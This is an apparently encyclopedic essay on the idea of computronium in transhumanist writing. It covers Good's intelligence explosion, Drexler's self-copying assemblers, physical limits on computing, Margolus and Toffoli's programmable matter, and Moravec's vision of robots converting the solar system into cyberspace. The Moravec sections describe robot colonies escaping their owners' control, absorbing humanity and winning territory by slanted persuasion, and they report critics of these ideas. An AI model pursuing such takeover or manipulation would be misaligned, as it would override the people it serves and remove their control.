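# Computronium and the conversion of matter into computers in early transhumanist writing

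## Background: the intelligence explosion, nanotechnology and the cost of computing

Computronium is matter arranged to be the best computer that amount of matter can make. The word began as a name for programmable matter, and many writers now use it loosely for anything engineered for dense computing. Between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, a number of transhumanists, people who want technology to carry human beings past their biological limits, came to expect that an intelligence that keeps growing would eventually start turning the matter it could reach into computers, first on its own planet, then around its star, then further out. They reasoned that it would need more and more computers, and that these would have to be made from the matter available.

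The transhumanists took the growing intelligence from a British statistician and the means of rebuilding matter from an American engineer.

### The intelligence explosion

In a lecture at IBM, the statistician I. J. Good (1959), who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supposed that someone had built a good enough machine for perhaps $100 million. Its owners could then set it to design a better machine, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He also expected the change to be abrupt, because he thought no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near a critical size.

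Later writers quote the version of the intelligence explosion argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which they usually date to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

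The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into three steps. First there will be AI as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He says this holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of inclination and deliberate prevention. The last step is Good's, and it assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that systems have in different amounts. The step also does not follow if the improvements keep shrinking, because the series could then level off even though each machine is better than the one before.

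Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster processors make faster designers of processors. Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecast, with computing power doubling at ever shorter intervals, was of a speed explosion. Chalmers grants that physics would stop either process short of infinity, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits. He concludes that speed and intelligence might both increase all the way to those limits. Matter organized to compute at those limits would be computronium.

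The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the event its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) described a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvements to the human brain. The first three depended heavily on better hardware. He thought competition would keep development going, since a government that banned an advance in automation would only ensure that someone else got it first.

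Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good, who had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, and Vinge's window has about four years left. Vinge also described how he might be wrong. At a 1992 workshop, some participants estimated that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, which could make the shortfall as large as a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might flatten in the early 2000s and leave the world with very powerful machines that never woke up.

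He was vaguer about the pace of the change itself. He wrote that developments people had expected in a million years would probably come in the next century, and as an extreme case he cited the novelist Greg Bear, who had pictured the major changes "happening in a matter of hours".

Bear's "Blood Music" appeared as a short story in 1983 and as a novel in 1985. A researcher, Vergil Ulam, turns his own blood cells into tiny computers and injects himself with them when his employer orders the work shut down. According to Kirkus Reviews' plot summary, the cells grow more intelligent than he is and begin to redirect his metabolism for their own purposes. They then spread to other people and absorb most of the living matter in North America.

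Bear's cells become more intelligent as they take over more matter. Good and Vinge do not link these two processes in their arguments, and neither proposed turning planets into computers. A machine could in principle improve itself for a long time by writing better programs for its existing hardware, and Chalmers thinks software has been a bigger obstacle than hardware. An intelligence explosion would lead to computronium only if extra hardware remained worth having and could be made quickly.

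### Machines that copy themselves

Vinge referred his readers to the engineer Eric Drexler for the quick way. Drexler observed that soil and ripe strawberries are different arrangements of atoms, and that every technology from chipped flint to machined aluminium has arranged atoms crudely, in bulk. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he proposed placing atoms one at a time with an assembler, a box of about a million atoms with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, which would bond atoms into place by following instructions on a tape. This programme is usually called molecular nanotechnology, a loose term. Open Philanthropy (2015) cautioned that "nanotechnology" alone now often refers to largely unrelated work in materials science.

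Drexler thought an assembler able to build almost anything could build another assembler. He reasoned that the mathematician John von Neumann had outlined the principles of self-copying machines by 1951, and that living cells already copy themselves. He opened his chapter with a NASA scientist's 1981 forecast of self-copying robots within twenty years. Drexler agreed that such robots were possible but did not endorse the timetable, and they were not built in that time.

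Drexler estimated that a self-copying machine, including its arms, tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms. He allowed a billion, to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about seventeen minutes. If every copy also made copies, the population would double 36 times in ten hours and reach 2³⁶, or more than 68 billion. The original working alone would make only 36 copies in that time.

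Drexler also said that the copies would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. The arithmetic is correct. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle put the mass of a billion-atom design from Drexler's Stanford course at about ten gigadaltons, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg. A machine of that mass would need 66 doublings, or 18 hours, to reach a tonne, and about 138 doublings, or 38 hours, to reach the mass of the Earth. Starting with a thousand machines instead of one would save less than three hours. Conversion became thinkable because, with repeated doubling, the size of the job hardly affects the time it takes, as long as the doubling can continue.

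Exponential self-replication cannot continue for long, as Drexler noted, because the bottle of chemicals feeding the machines would run dry. He expected later machines to break down rock for raw material and build solar collectors for power. Power is the main difficulty. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated that the natural radioactivity of ordinary rock yields at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre, while the nanomachine designs of the time needed at least 100,000. Heat from the Earth's interior adds only a twentieth of a watt per square metre at the surface. Rock is also poor in carbon, the main ingredient of many of these designs, at about 0.03 per cent by weight against 23 per cent in living things.

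Living matter is a much better target than rock because it contains both carbon and fuel. This is why "grey goo", the best-known nightmare of nanotechnology, involves runaway replicators eating the biosphere rather than the mountains. (By 2004 Drexler was trying to calm that fear; the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix on safe manufacturing by exponential growth.) Bear's cells, which ate people and other organisms, also used the part of the planet that is easiest to convert. Converting the rest requires energy from outside, most obviously from the Sun.

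### The extropians

The people who combined the ideas of Good, Vinge and Drexler called themselves extropians. In 1988 Max More, a philosopher, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started a small magazine in California called *Extropy*. The title was their word for the opposite of entropy, by which they meant order, intelligence, vitality and the capacity to improve. The magazine ran essays on life extension, nanotechnology, copying minds into computers, and libertarian politics. More went on to lead an Extropy Institute, and the extropians had an email list from 1991.

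The list mattered more than the magazine for the history of computronium. Someone would post a design for a planet-sized computer or an estimate of how fast machines could take a planet apart, and others would go through the physics. Anders Sandberg, Robert Bradbury, Eugen Leitl, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky all wrote there. Some of this work later became papers, but much of it stayed in emails and on personal web pages, which mixed careful calculations with unchecked guesses.

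In *Beyond Extropy* (2013), Joshua Raulerson traces the philosophical side of the extropians' interest in computing to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener regarded entropy as an enemy that human intelligence could resist because it had no strategy of its own. The extropians adopted this idea and added machine computation as a means of resistance. On this view, a lifeless planet is wasted matter and turning it into a computer is an improvement, which helps to explain why many of them wrote about conversion with enthusiasm. Raulerson complains that they overlooked Wiener's belief that a simple faith in progress was a sign of weakness.

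### What computing costs

However clever its designer, a block of computronium has to obey the same physics as a pocket calculator.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, explained why erasing information takes energy. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and after erasure it has one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the erasure must release enough heat to raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much. The minimum heat per bit, known as the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second.

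In principle, a reversible computer can avoid this energy loss by computing without erasing information, because it keeps enough information at every step to run that step backwards. But it must run slowly to keep its other energy losses small, and it still has to erase the records left over from correcting errors.

A computer in space can shed heat only by radiation. An ideal surface at room temperature radiates about 460 watts per square metre, and this figure rises with the fourth power of the temperature. This offsets much of the advantage of running a computer cold. At half the temperature, erasing a bit produces half as much heat, but the surface radiates only a sixteenth as much, so the computer can erase only an eighth as many bits per second. A larger computer is also harder to cool because it has less surface per kilogram.

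Freitas applied the same kind of accounting to grey goo. He found that machines already spread evenly over the Earth's living matter, with a new generation every hundred seconds, would convert it in about two hours. But he assumed that each kilogram converted gives off about 100 million joules, so a conversion slow enough to warm the globe by only 4°C would take around twenty months. He chose 4°C because climatologists would notice it almost immediately, so twenty months is the time for a barely conspicuous conversion. A faster one is physically possible, but the world's living matter comes to roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, and converting all of it in a few hours would release enough heat to warm the entire atmosphere by about 100°C. Bear's timetable is therefore physically plausible, though the heat would probably have killed his characters.

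The Sun offers far more energy than anything on Earth, but only about one part in two billion reaches us, according to Edge's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an old civilisation might surround its star with collectors and catch most of the light. Others named this arrangement the Dyson sphere, although a swarm of separate collectors is more plausible than a solid shell. At the Landauer limit and room temperature, the Sun's whole output could power about 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second. The sphere would need a radius of about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun to radiate the heat away at that temperature.

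Signals would take a long time to cross a computer the size of the Earth, because they cannot travel faster than light. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second and takes about 43 milliseconds to cover a distance equal to the Earth's diameter. A processor running at a billion steps per second completes more than 40 million steps in that time. A larger machine can therefore do more things at once, but it takes longer to do anything that involves all its parts.

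The conversion of matter also cannot spread faster than light, and it may spread far more slowly. Freitas supposed that airborne self-copying machines would drift at about wind speed, ten metres a second. From one starting point, they would need about 23 days to reach the far side of the Earth. Starting from ten thousand points would cut this to six hours, but something would first have to carry the machines there.

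## The word computronium: from programmable matter to the best possible computer

The word "computronium" comes from research on simulating fluids, magnets and other physical systems with special hardware. Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, who did this work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called their idea programmable matter. In a 1991 paper they proposed a block of tiny, identical processors, each exchanging data only with its neighbours. Loading a different rule into the processors would make the block imitate a different material. In *Programmable matter kicks off*, the science writer Philip Ball (2014) notes that people often trace the idea of programmable matter to this paper. The phrase is slightly older. Toffoli's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists a 1990 talk at Argonne National Laboratories called "Programmable Matter".

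### How a block of processors imitates a material

The mathematical model behind the proposal is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each hold a few bits. At every tick of a clock, each cell takes a new state from a table shared by all the cells, according to the current states of certain nearby cells. *Invertible Cellular Automata* (Toffoli and Margolus, 1990) compares these grids to the differential equations of ordinary physics, but notes that a computer can follow a cellular automaton exactly, without rounding errors.

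The two men were most interested in invertible automata, in which every state of the grid has exactly one possible predecessor. Such a grid can run backwards, as the microscopic laws of physics can. Margolus gives a simple example in *Crystalline Computation* (1998). Each square of a checkerboard holds a 0 or a 1. In the first step the black squares stay fixed, and a white square flips if exactly two of its four neighbours hold a 1. A white square that holds a 0, with 1s above and to the right of it and 0s below and to the left, therefore becomes a 1. A white square with three 1s around it doesn't change. In the next step the white squares stay fixed and the same rule applies to the black ones.

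Repeating a step on the same colour undoes it. The neighbours of a white square are all black and have not changed, so the square in the example still has exactly two 1s beside it and flips back to 0. The rule also conserves energy, as physicists define it in simple models of magnets. Each pair of neighbouring squares has one energy if the two match and another if they differ. A square that flips matches two of its neighbours before the flip and the other two afterwards, so the total energy stays the same.

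Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, is not invertible. A lone 1 surrounded by 0s turns into a 0 and leaves no trace. Margolus reports that on a grid of about four million cells, a random start in Life typically leads through fewer than 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) states before the grid begins to repeat itself. An invertible grid must return to its first state before it can repeat any other, which usually takes enormously longer.

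A different rule imitates a gas. Particles travel in straight lines across the grid, and two that meet head-on leave at right angles. When Toffoli and Margolus ran this rule in the early 1980s, starting with a dense square of particles, a round pressure wave spread out from the square. This amazed them, because the rule allows movement in only four directions. The four-direction gas was too crude to reproduce real fluid flow, but other researchers found that six directions on a triangular grid are enough at low speeds.

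In practice, such a block could imitate only some materials. Margolus recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out in 1981 that the only known general way to simulate a quantum system on an ordinary computer needs a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of particles. A block of ordinary processors could therefore imitate water flowing through a pipe much more easily than the quantum behaviour of the water's molecules.

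### CAM-8

The graphical workstations of the early 1980s took minutes to compute each new view of a grid, so Toffoli built a machine that kept the grid in memory chips and updated it as fast as a screen could display it. After several generations of these machines, Margolus and Toffoli wrote in *Cellular Automata Machines* (1987) that their advantages were so great that it was "absurd" to use any other computer for large experiments with cellular automata.

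Their most ambitious machine, CAM-8, first ran in 1992. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had paid about $2.8 million towards it under a contract that began in 1989. Toffoli describes CAM-8 as embodying the concept of programmable matter, though its designers built it with ordinary memory chips. They divided the grid among processors connected in a three-dimensional mesh, so that each processor handled a large region rather than a single cell. The machine shifted chosen bits across the grid, then worked through the cells one after another, replacing the bits in each with an entry from a lookup table. With different tables, it simulated the flow of a fluid around a half-cylinder, a chemical reaction and the growth of crystals.

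CAM-8 worked as planned but had little influence. According to Margolus, this was partly because gases on a grid proved less suitable for simulating highly turbulent flow than people had hoped. Another reason he gives is that most of the likely users already had access to supercomputers, which he reckoned were a thousand times less cost-effective for this work but came with familiar software and good support. On his web page, *Norm Margolus*, he also writes that DARPA cancelled all its parallel processing projects before anyone had built a CAM-8 large enough for the simulations he most wanted to run.

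### Why Margolus expected crystals

In *CAM-8* (1993), a paper on the machine, Margolus wrote that computers can reach the greatest density of computing that physics allows only by copying the locality of physical law, so that each part interacts only with the parts next to it. In *Crystalline Computation* he predicted that the most powerful large general-purpose computers of the distant future would be crystals, meaning regular arrays of identical, invertible elements. He and Toffoli had recommended such machines for one kind of program in 1987, but he now expected their descendants to be the best for almost everything.

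His first reason was that signals take time to cross a large machine, so parts of a calculation that need to communicate quickly have to be close together. Conventional computers hide this from programmers, but Margolus thought that anyone who wanted much faster machines would eventually have to lay out calculations spatially.

He also considered heat, which is harder to remove from a larger block. Invertible elements could in principle avoid the heat that, by Landauer's principle, erasing information releases, so a designer could stack them in three dimensions without the block overheating.

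He argued that identical elements would make the machine easier to design, build, test and control. Any irregularity that a task required would go into the program. He saw an early form of this in gate arrays, chips with a regular grid of logic elements that engineers later connect for a particular purpose.

A crystal of this kind also has to be able to run any program. Toffoli showed in 1976 that an invertible grid can do this, although Arthur Burks had conjectured that it was impossible and another computer scientist had appeared to prove him right. In a later design by Margolus, based on an idea of the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, the grid does logic by imitating billiard balls. A ball at a certain point stands for a 1, and an empty point stands for a 0. Two balls that arrive together knock each other onto new paths, so a ball on one of the new paths means that both inputs were 1.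 With enough collisions, and fixed mirrors to steer the balls, one can build any logic circuit.

The argument from signal speed is the strongest of the three, because no signal can travel faster than light. The argument from heat depends on how well reversible computing works in practice. The preference for identical elements is a judgement about convenience, and the history of CAM-8 counts against it, since most researchers chose machines that were less efficient but easier to use. A crystal is also poorly suited to calculations whose distant parts must keep exchanging data, because every message must pass from cell to cell. Graphics processors have since made large arrays of identical arithmetic units common, but they constantly erase information and rely on shared memory, so the forecast has only partly come true.

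Margolus wrote that, with elements the size of molecules, a small chunk of "this computeronium" would have more memory and processing power than all the world's computers combined. This is easy to believe, at least for memory. If storing one bit took a thousand atoms, twelve grams of carbon would hold about 6 × 10²⁰ bits, or 75 billion gigabytes. That is about twelve gigabytes for every person alive in 1998, when a new home computer had a few gigabytes of storage and most people had no computer.

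Margolus did not think these crystals would be quantum computers, which work on many calculations in superposition. He expected that keeping a superposition intact across a large machine, if possible at all, would be too difficult to be worthwhile except for very specialised tasks.

### Who coined the word

The word "computronium" was in print by 17 February 1990, when *Science News* ran a feature called "Computronium", subtitled "The 'Element' That Imitates". Many accounts date the word to "Speculating in Precious Computronium", an article by the journalist Ivan Amato that appeared in *Science* eighteen months later, on 23 August 1991.

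Anders Sandberg's glossary of transhumanist terms instead credits the word to Eugen Leitl of the extropians' list. In November 1998 Christophe Delriviere asked Leitl whether he had coined it or found it in a book or in science fiction. Leitl (1998) did not claim to have coined it and replied only with the passage from *Crystalline Computation* about crystals of identical elements.

In Leitl's copy of the passage, the word is "computronium", without the extra "e" in the version that Margolus posted online. Leitl may have corrected the spelling, but he was more likely quoting another draft, because the reference numbers in his copy are each one lower than in the posted version and the wording differs slightly in one place. Margolus may therefore have used both spellings himself.

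Where Margolus used the word "computronium", he cited a chapter he had written on the physical limits of computing. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists the chapter as part of *Nanotechnology: Research and Perspectives*, a 1992 book containing the proceedings of the Foresight Institute's first conference on nanotechnology. The citation may refer only to the idea, so it does not establish where the word came from. But people interested in Drexler's machines could have read Margolus's ideas about ideal computers in this book well before 1998, which is one way the word might have reached the extropians.

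Leitl almost certainly did not coin "computronium", because *Science News* printed the word before the extropians had an email list. He may have made it popular on the list, which would explain why Sandberg credits him. The word could have come from Toffoli, Margolus, one of their colleagues or a journalist looking for a headline. Toffoli's CV mentions programmable matter many times but never computronium, so the word may have started as a nickname that he did not use in formal work.

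### Three definitions

Sandberg's glossary defines computronium as matter that supports computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary and the Lextropicon, a dictionary of words that extropians had coined or adopted, both define it more narrowly, as matter that is a computer of maximum efficiency. An ordinary silicon chip meets Sandberg's definition but falls far short of the other two.

People on the list were not strict about it. In a thread of December 1999, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Jeff Davis asked whether there would be "a type of 'computronium'" that used superconductors, and whether the lack of electrical resistance would let it run with almost no waste heat. He was treating computronium as a family of materials, some better than others. (Superconductors would remove the heat from resistance, but erasing a bit would still cost at least the Landauer limit.)

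The stricter definition also has a problem, because "maximum efficiency" could mean the most operations per second from a kilogram of matter, the most operations from a joule of energy, or the most storage. These aims conflict. A reversible computer, for example, saves energy by running slowly, so the design that uses the least energy is not the fastest. Physicists can calculate an upper limit on how fast a kilogram of matter can compute, but they cannot learn from that limit how to build the machine or whether its owner would want speed.

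The two meanings are easy to confuse because, if Margolus was right, they describe the same object. A uniform block of tiny processors could imitate other materials and would also be the densest computer physics allows. Later writers kept his conclusion about density and mostly dropped the idea of imitating other materials. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Computronium*, for example, credits Margolus and Toffoli with introducing the word for matter that processes information at the maximum density physical law permits. The subtitle in *Science News* suggests that imitation was still the attraction in 1990.

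The meaning of "programmable matter" has meanwhile moved away from computing. Sophia Chen (2021), reporting for the American Physical Society, explains that the term now refers to materials that change their shape, elasticity or electrical properties in response to chosen triggers. Such materials may do very little computing. One of her examples is a sheet from MIT that folds itself into a small robot, moves about, carries loads and then dissolves in acetone.

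### From "wave" to "shockwave"

Early writers called the spread of conversion through space a "wave" or a "wavefront". "Shockwave" is now familiar from "utilitronium shockwave", a wave that turns matter into whatever produces the most happiness. It is unclear who first used "shockwave" for a wave of conversion, or when.

The comparison with a physical shock wave is fairly good. A shock wave moves faster than sound travels in the material ahead of it, so no sound arrives before it does. A conversion wave could not travel faster than light, but it might come close. If one set out from ten light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light, astronomers could see it start only about 37 days before it arrived. The comparison is weaker for energy. The blast from a single explosion fades as it spreads, whereas a conversion wave would collect new material and energy at every star it reached. It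 would be more like a detonation, in which explosive material burning behind the shock keeps driving it forward.

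## Moravec: robots that turn space into cyberspace

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described matter being converted into mind before the word "computronium" had appeared in print. His book *Mind Children* (1988) is mostly about how robots could match human intelligence within about forty years. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, ends with a civilisation spreading outward from the Sun and "converting nonlife into mind".

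Moravec worked out the reasons over the next decade. He wrote a first version, *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992), for a talk to the American Library Association, and *Extropy* printed it in March 1993. The fullest version is *The Senses Have No Future* (Moravec, 1997), a lecture he gave in Bonn, and the last chapters of his book *Robot* (1998) cover the same material. He called the end product "cyberspace", meaning a region where all the matter is either computing or storing useful data and the inhabitants are programs.

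### How the frontier closes

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected companies run entirely by robots to move their largest and most dangerous research into space, where sunlight is plentiful and they could avoid taxes. A small "seed" colony could land on an asteroid and build everything else from local material. The colony would obey human laws as long as it belonged to a company on Earth. If the company failed, the colony would continue on its own. Moravec told Charles Platt, in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Moravec also wanted Earth to expel people who had turned themselves into robots, and they would then join these colonies.

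The expansion would begin as a land rush. Robots at the edge of the settled region could grow by taking empty territory, but those further back would have neighbours on every side. As the region grew, a larger share of it would be interior, because volume increases faster than surface area. A frontier one light year deep makes up 27 per cent of a sphere ten light years in radius, but 0.3 per cent of one a thousand light years in radius.

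In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec compared the outer robots to frontiersmen and the inner ones to white-collar workers. An inner robot can get ahead only by outthinking its neighbours, so any part of its body that merely lifts or pushes would be more useful as a processor. It therefore turns its limbs, sense organs and spare matter into computing elements, then shrinks them to fit in more and run them faster. Its physical activity dwindles, and each improvement in its mind helps it find the next one.

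Eventually the robots' old bodies link into one network, and their minds move around it as software. In the Bonn lecture, this cyberspace spreads faster than the robots did, catches up with their frontier and becomes a "bubble of Mind expanding at near lightspeed". In Moravec's *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot*, the colonising robots disappear into "increasingly pure thinking stuff".

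The last step of Moravec's argument is the weakest. Cyberspace could spread quickly through territory that robots had already settled, because software can travel along their communication links at the speed of light. Beyond the frontier, there would be no hardware to receive it until probes arrived, so the combined wave could go no faster than the fastest probe. Moravec assumed that powerful minds would find a way to send probes at nearly the speed of light, but he did not propose one.

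Moravec also noticed that places a fixed distance apart would seem to move further apart as their inhabitants' thinking sped up. If a mind and its surroundings both ran a thousand times faster, nothing nearby would seem different, but the 1.3 seconds a radio signal takes to travel from the Earth to the Moon would feel like 21 minutes. A signal from the Sun would seem to take nearly six days. Denser storage would add to the effect by putting more content between any two points. Moravec concluded that a mature cyberspace would in effect be much bigger than the physical universe it replaced.

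### Cities in the solar system

To give an idea of how much bigger, Moravec estimated how many people the solar system could hold as stored data.

Moravec first estimated that a human brain would fit in less than 10¹⁵ bits. Case's review of *Robot*, *Progress in Robotics* (2000), explains that in the book Moravec counted about one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 8 × 10¹⁴ bits. He allowed a thousand times as much for a simulated body and its surroundings, which makes 10¹⁸ bits per person. A city of a million people would then need 10²⁴ bits.

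Moravec put the number of atoms in the solar system at 10⁵⁶. At 100 atoms per bit, they could store 10⁵⁴ bits, enough for 10³⁰ cities at 10²⁴ bits each. A galaxy of 10¹¹ stars would have room for 10⁴¹ cities. With 10¹¹ galaxies in the visible universe, the total should be 10⁵², but he wrote 10⁵¹. The error already appears in the copy of the talk that Asbahr (1992) posted as *Hans Moravec's Speech*.

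Moravec considered 100 atoms per bit conservative. A calculation by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein suggested that the mass and volume of a single hydrogen atom could hold about a megabyte. This figure is an upper limit, and nobody knows how to build a memory that comes near it.

A bigger problem is that nearly all the atoms are in the Sun. The true total is closer to 10⁵⁷, but the planets have only about 10⁵⁴, mostly hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn. If the robots left the Sun alone, they would have enough atoms for 10²⁸ cities.

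Stored people would need power to think, which would be a good reason to leave the Sun alone. Moravec estimated that a brain is equivalent to a computer running ten trillion instructions a second, so the 10³⁶ people in his 10³⁰ cities would need 10⁴⁹ instructions a second. At the Landauer limit and room temperature, the Sun's whole output could power about 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second. Even if each instruction erased only one bit and simulating bodies took no power, these people would think at a hundredth of normal speed. The 10³⁴ people stored in the planets would need 10⁴⁷ instructions a second, which the Sun could just about supply on the same generous assumptions. Reversible computing might raise the limit, but without it, power would limit the population before storage did, though the population would still be enormous.

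### What becomes of people

Moravec expected human beings to do very well for a while. Robots would do all the work, governments would tax the companies that owned them, and everyone would receive a pension from birth. Anyone who wanted more than a long and comfortable retirement could become a machine. In *After Life*, a robot surgeon copies an awake patient's brain into a computer one layer at a time, checking each copy against the original tissue before removing the tissue.

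Moravec did not think these uploaded people would fare well in cyberspace. He wrote that people in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, and inferred that a human mind needs at least the illusion of a body to stay sane. A program native to cyberspace would not need that illusion. A chess program, for example, plays without any representation of wooden pieces or the opponent's stare. He compared an uploaded person among such programs to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

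The illusion of a body and surroundings would also use a lot of memory and computing time, which the inhabitants of cyberspace would have to earn. Those who earned too little would shrink and disappear or merge with others. By Moravec's figures, the simulated body and surroundings take up about 999 of every 1,000 bits that a person needs, so someone who gave them up could live on a thousandth of the storage.

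He expected people to give them up gradually. They might start by simulating only the details they noticed. Then, to keep up with the native programs, they might buy replacements for some of their own mental processes. Moravec thought the resulting minds might be wonderful, but he did not think they would be human.

Moravec expected people who stayed on Earth to be absorbed too, because the robots guarding the planet would be helpless against a wave that could take over the material they were made of. He told Platt that the takeover would be "swift and painless", and that the new minds would be interested in human beings as their ancestors. Cyberspace would have enough spare room to record whatever it absorbed, and the people it recorded might carry on in simulation without noticing any change.

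Moravec thought the same minds would re-create people who had died long before, sometimes accurately and sometimes with embellishments. Human history would then happen once in the physical world and many times in simulation, so he concluded that the present moment is almost certainly a simulation. He took for granted that such minds would bother to simulate human lives in detail and that the simulated people would be conscious, and his conclusion depends on both assumptions.

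### The critics

The physicist Roger Penrose attacked the second assumption in his 1990 review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. He thought human understanding involves something no computer can reproduce, and he complained that Moravec never told readers the question was controversial. Penrose wrote that if computers could outdo people without being conscious, handing the planet over to them would leave it ruled by "insentient robots".

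Penrose also called it a "total misconception" that future computers could reconstruct the dead by running the laws of physics backwards, since nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough. This is a strong objection to accurate resurrection. Moravec still told Platt in 1995 that machines could trace atomic events back in time, but by 1997 he was writing of minds that would deduce the past from clues, like a far more capable Sherlock Holmes. Clues can support a plausible reconstruction without settling every detail. Penrose's objection therefore doesn't defeat Moravec's argument that we probably live in a simulation, which requires only that the simulated people be plausible.

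Moravec's open letter to Penrose appeared in a 1992 book from the librarians' meeting. The philosopher Colin McGinn later reviewed *Robot* for the *New York Times* and called its last chapter "bizarre and incomprehensible". Moravec (1999) set out his general defence of machine minds in his reply, *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"*. He argued that computer scientists find meaning in patterns every day. The same pattern in a computer's memory may stand for a number, a piece of text or a robot's belief, depending on how the program uses it. He saw no reason why thoughts and feelings should be different.

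Other critics disliked the future Moravec described, whether or not it was possible. According to Platt, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Moravec answered that robots would be humanity's children, and that their taking over would be no more an extinction than one generation replacing another. Greg Burch, an ally of Moravec and a director of the Extropy Institute, recommended *Robot* to the extropians' list but had misgivings about the cosmic chapters in its "highly speculative last third".

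Some of Moravec's nearer forecasts were wrong. He expected general-purpose robots to work in factories, offices and some homes by 2010, and they did not. He also told Platt that unemployment in Europe, which he put at about 15 per cent, would essentially never fall again. By 2024 the rate in the European Union was about 6 per cent. These failures count against his timetable more than against his argument about space, which concerns events in 2100 or later.

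### Does competition force conversion?

Moravec's argument about space assumes that rivals can take each other's territory. In *The Age of Robots*, a being that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be "eaten", and its matter and energy then serve somebody else's goals. Even a robot that would prefer to leave its moon intact must therefore convert it, or lose it to another robot that will.

Competition among robots would probably not turn everything into processors. A computer also needs collectors for its power and radiators for its waste heat, and a robot that had converted its last arm could not defend itself against a neighbour that had kept one. Moravec answered that a sufficiently clever mind would hardly need physical force, because it could win by persuasion or by rearranging matter on a very fine scale. This may be true when one mind is much cleverer than the other, but it is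 less convincing when they are nearly equal.

In Moravec's scenario, laws at first hold back conversion on Earth. Human voters would build these laws into every company's software. The laws would oblige companies to act together against outlaws and force any company that grew too large to split up. Platt objected that the system looked unstable. Moravec agreed, and said that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. The laws eventually fail because they apply only on Earth, while the robots in space develop faster and come back. Coordination could therefore prevent forced conversion, but only if it covered everyone able to grow quickly and started before any of them got far ahead.

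Secure property rights would also remove much of the pressure to convert matter. A robot that left its moon unconverted would become poorer than its neighbours but would not lose the moon. Moravec's cyberspace already needs some property rights, because its inhabitants buy and sell memory and computing time. He also gave two good reasons why robots might respect them: fighting wastes energy and lets a third party "eat the pieces", and immortal beings with long memories would value a reputation for honesty. Owners would probably still convert a great deal of matter for profit, but they would not be forced to. The main gap in this protection is manipulation. Some of Moravec's robots win territory by giving their neighbours useful information with a subtle slant, and a law against theft would not stop an owner from being persuaded to accept a bad bargain.

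In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom took seriously the possibility that unchecked evolution among future minds would eliminate everything people care about. According to a summary of his reasoning in the LessWrong article *economic consequences of agi*, minds living at subsistence level would lose out to leaner competitors if they kept up anything as inefficient as human culture. Moravec expected something very similar to happen to uploaded people, but Bostrom considered it a catastrophe. He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of mind succeed. A power strong enough to enforce such a policy would have no rivals to fear and could leave the planets alone, but even without competition it could convert them all because it wanted the computers.

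Such a power would struggle to govern more than one star by sending messages. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, exchanging a question and answer with the nearest star would seem to take about 8,500 years. The power would have to send out machines that followed its policy without supervision. Moravec thought that robots might protect their basic principles in a "constitution" that they rarely changed. But he expected small changes to occur anyway, and the constitutions that spread best to become more common. If he was right, competition would eventually return even to a region that one power had settled. A single power could prevent this only if its machines copied their principles almost perfectly, or corrected one another when they strayed.

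## Yudkowsky: computing power that doubles ever faster

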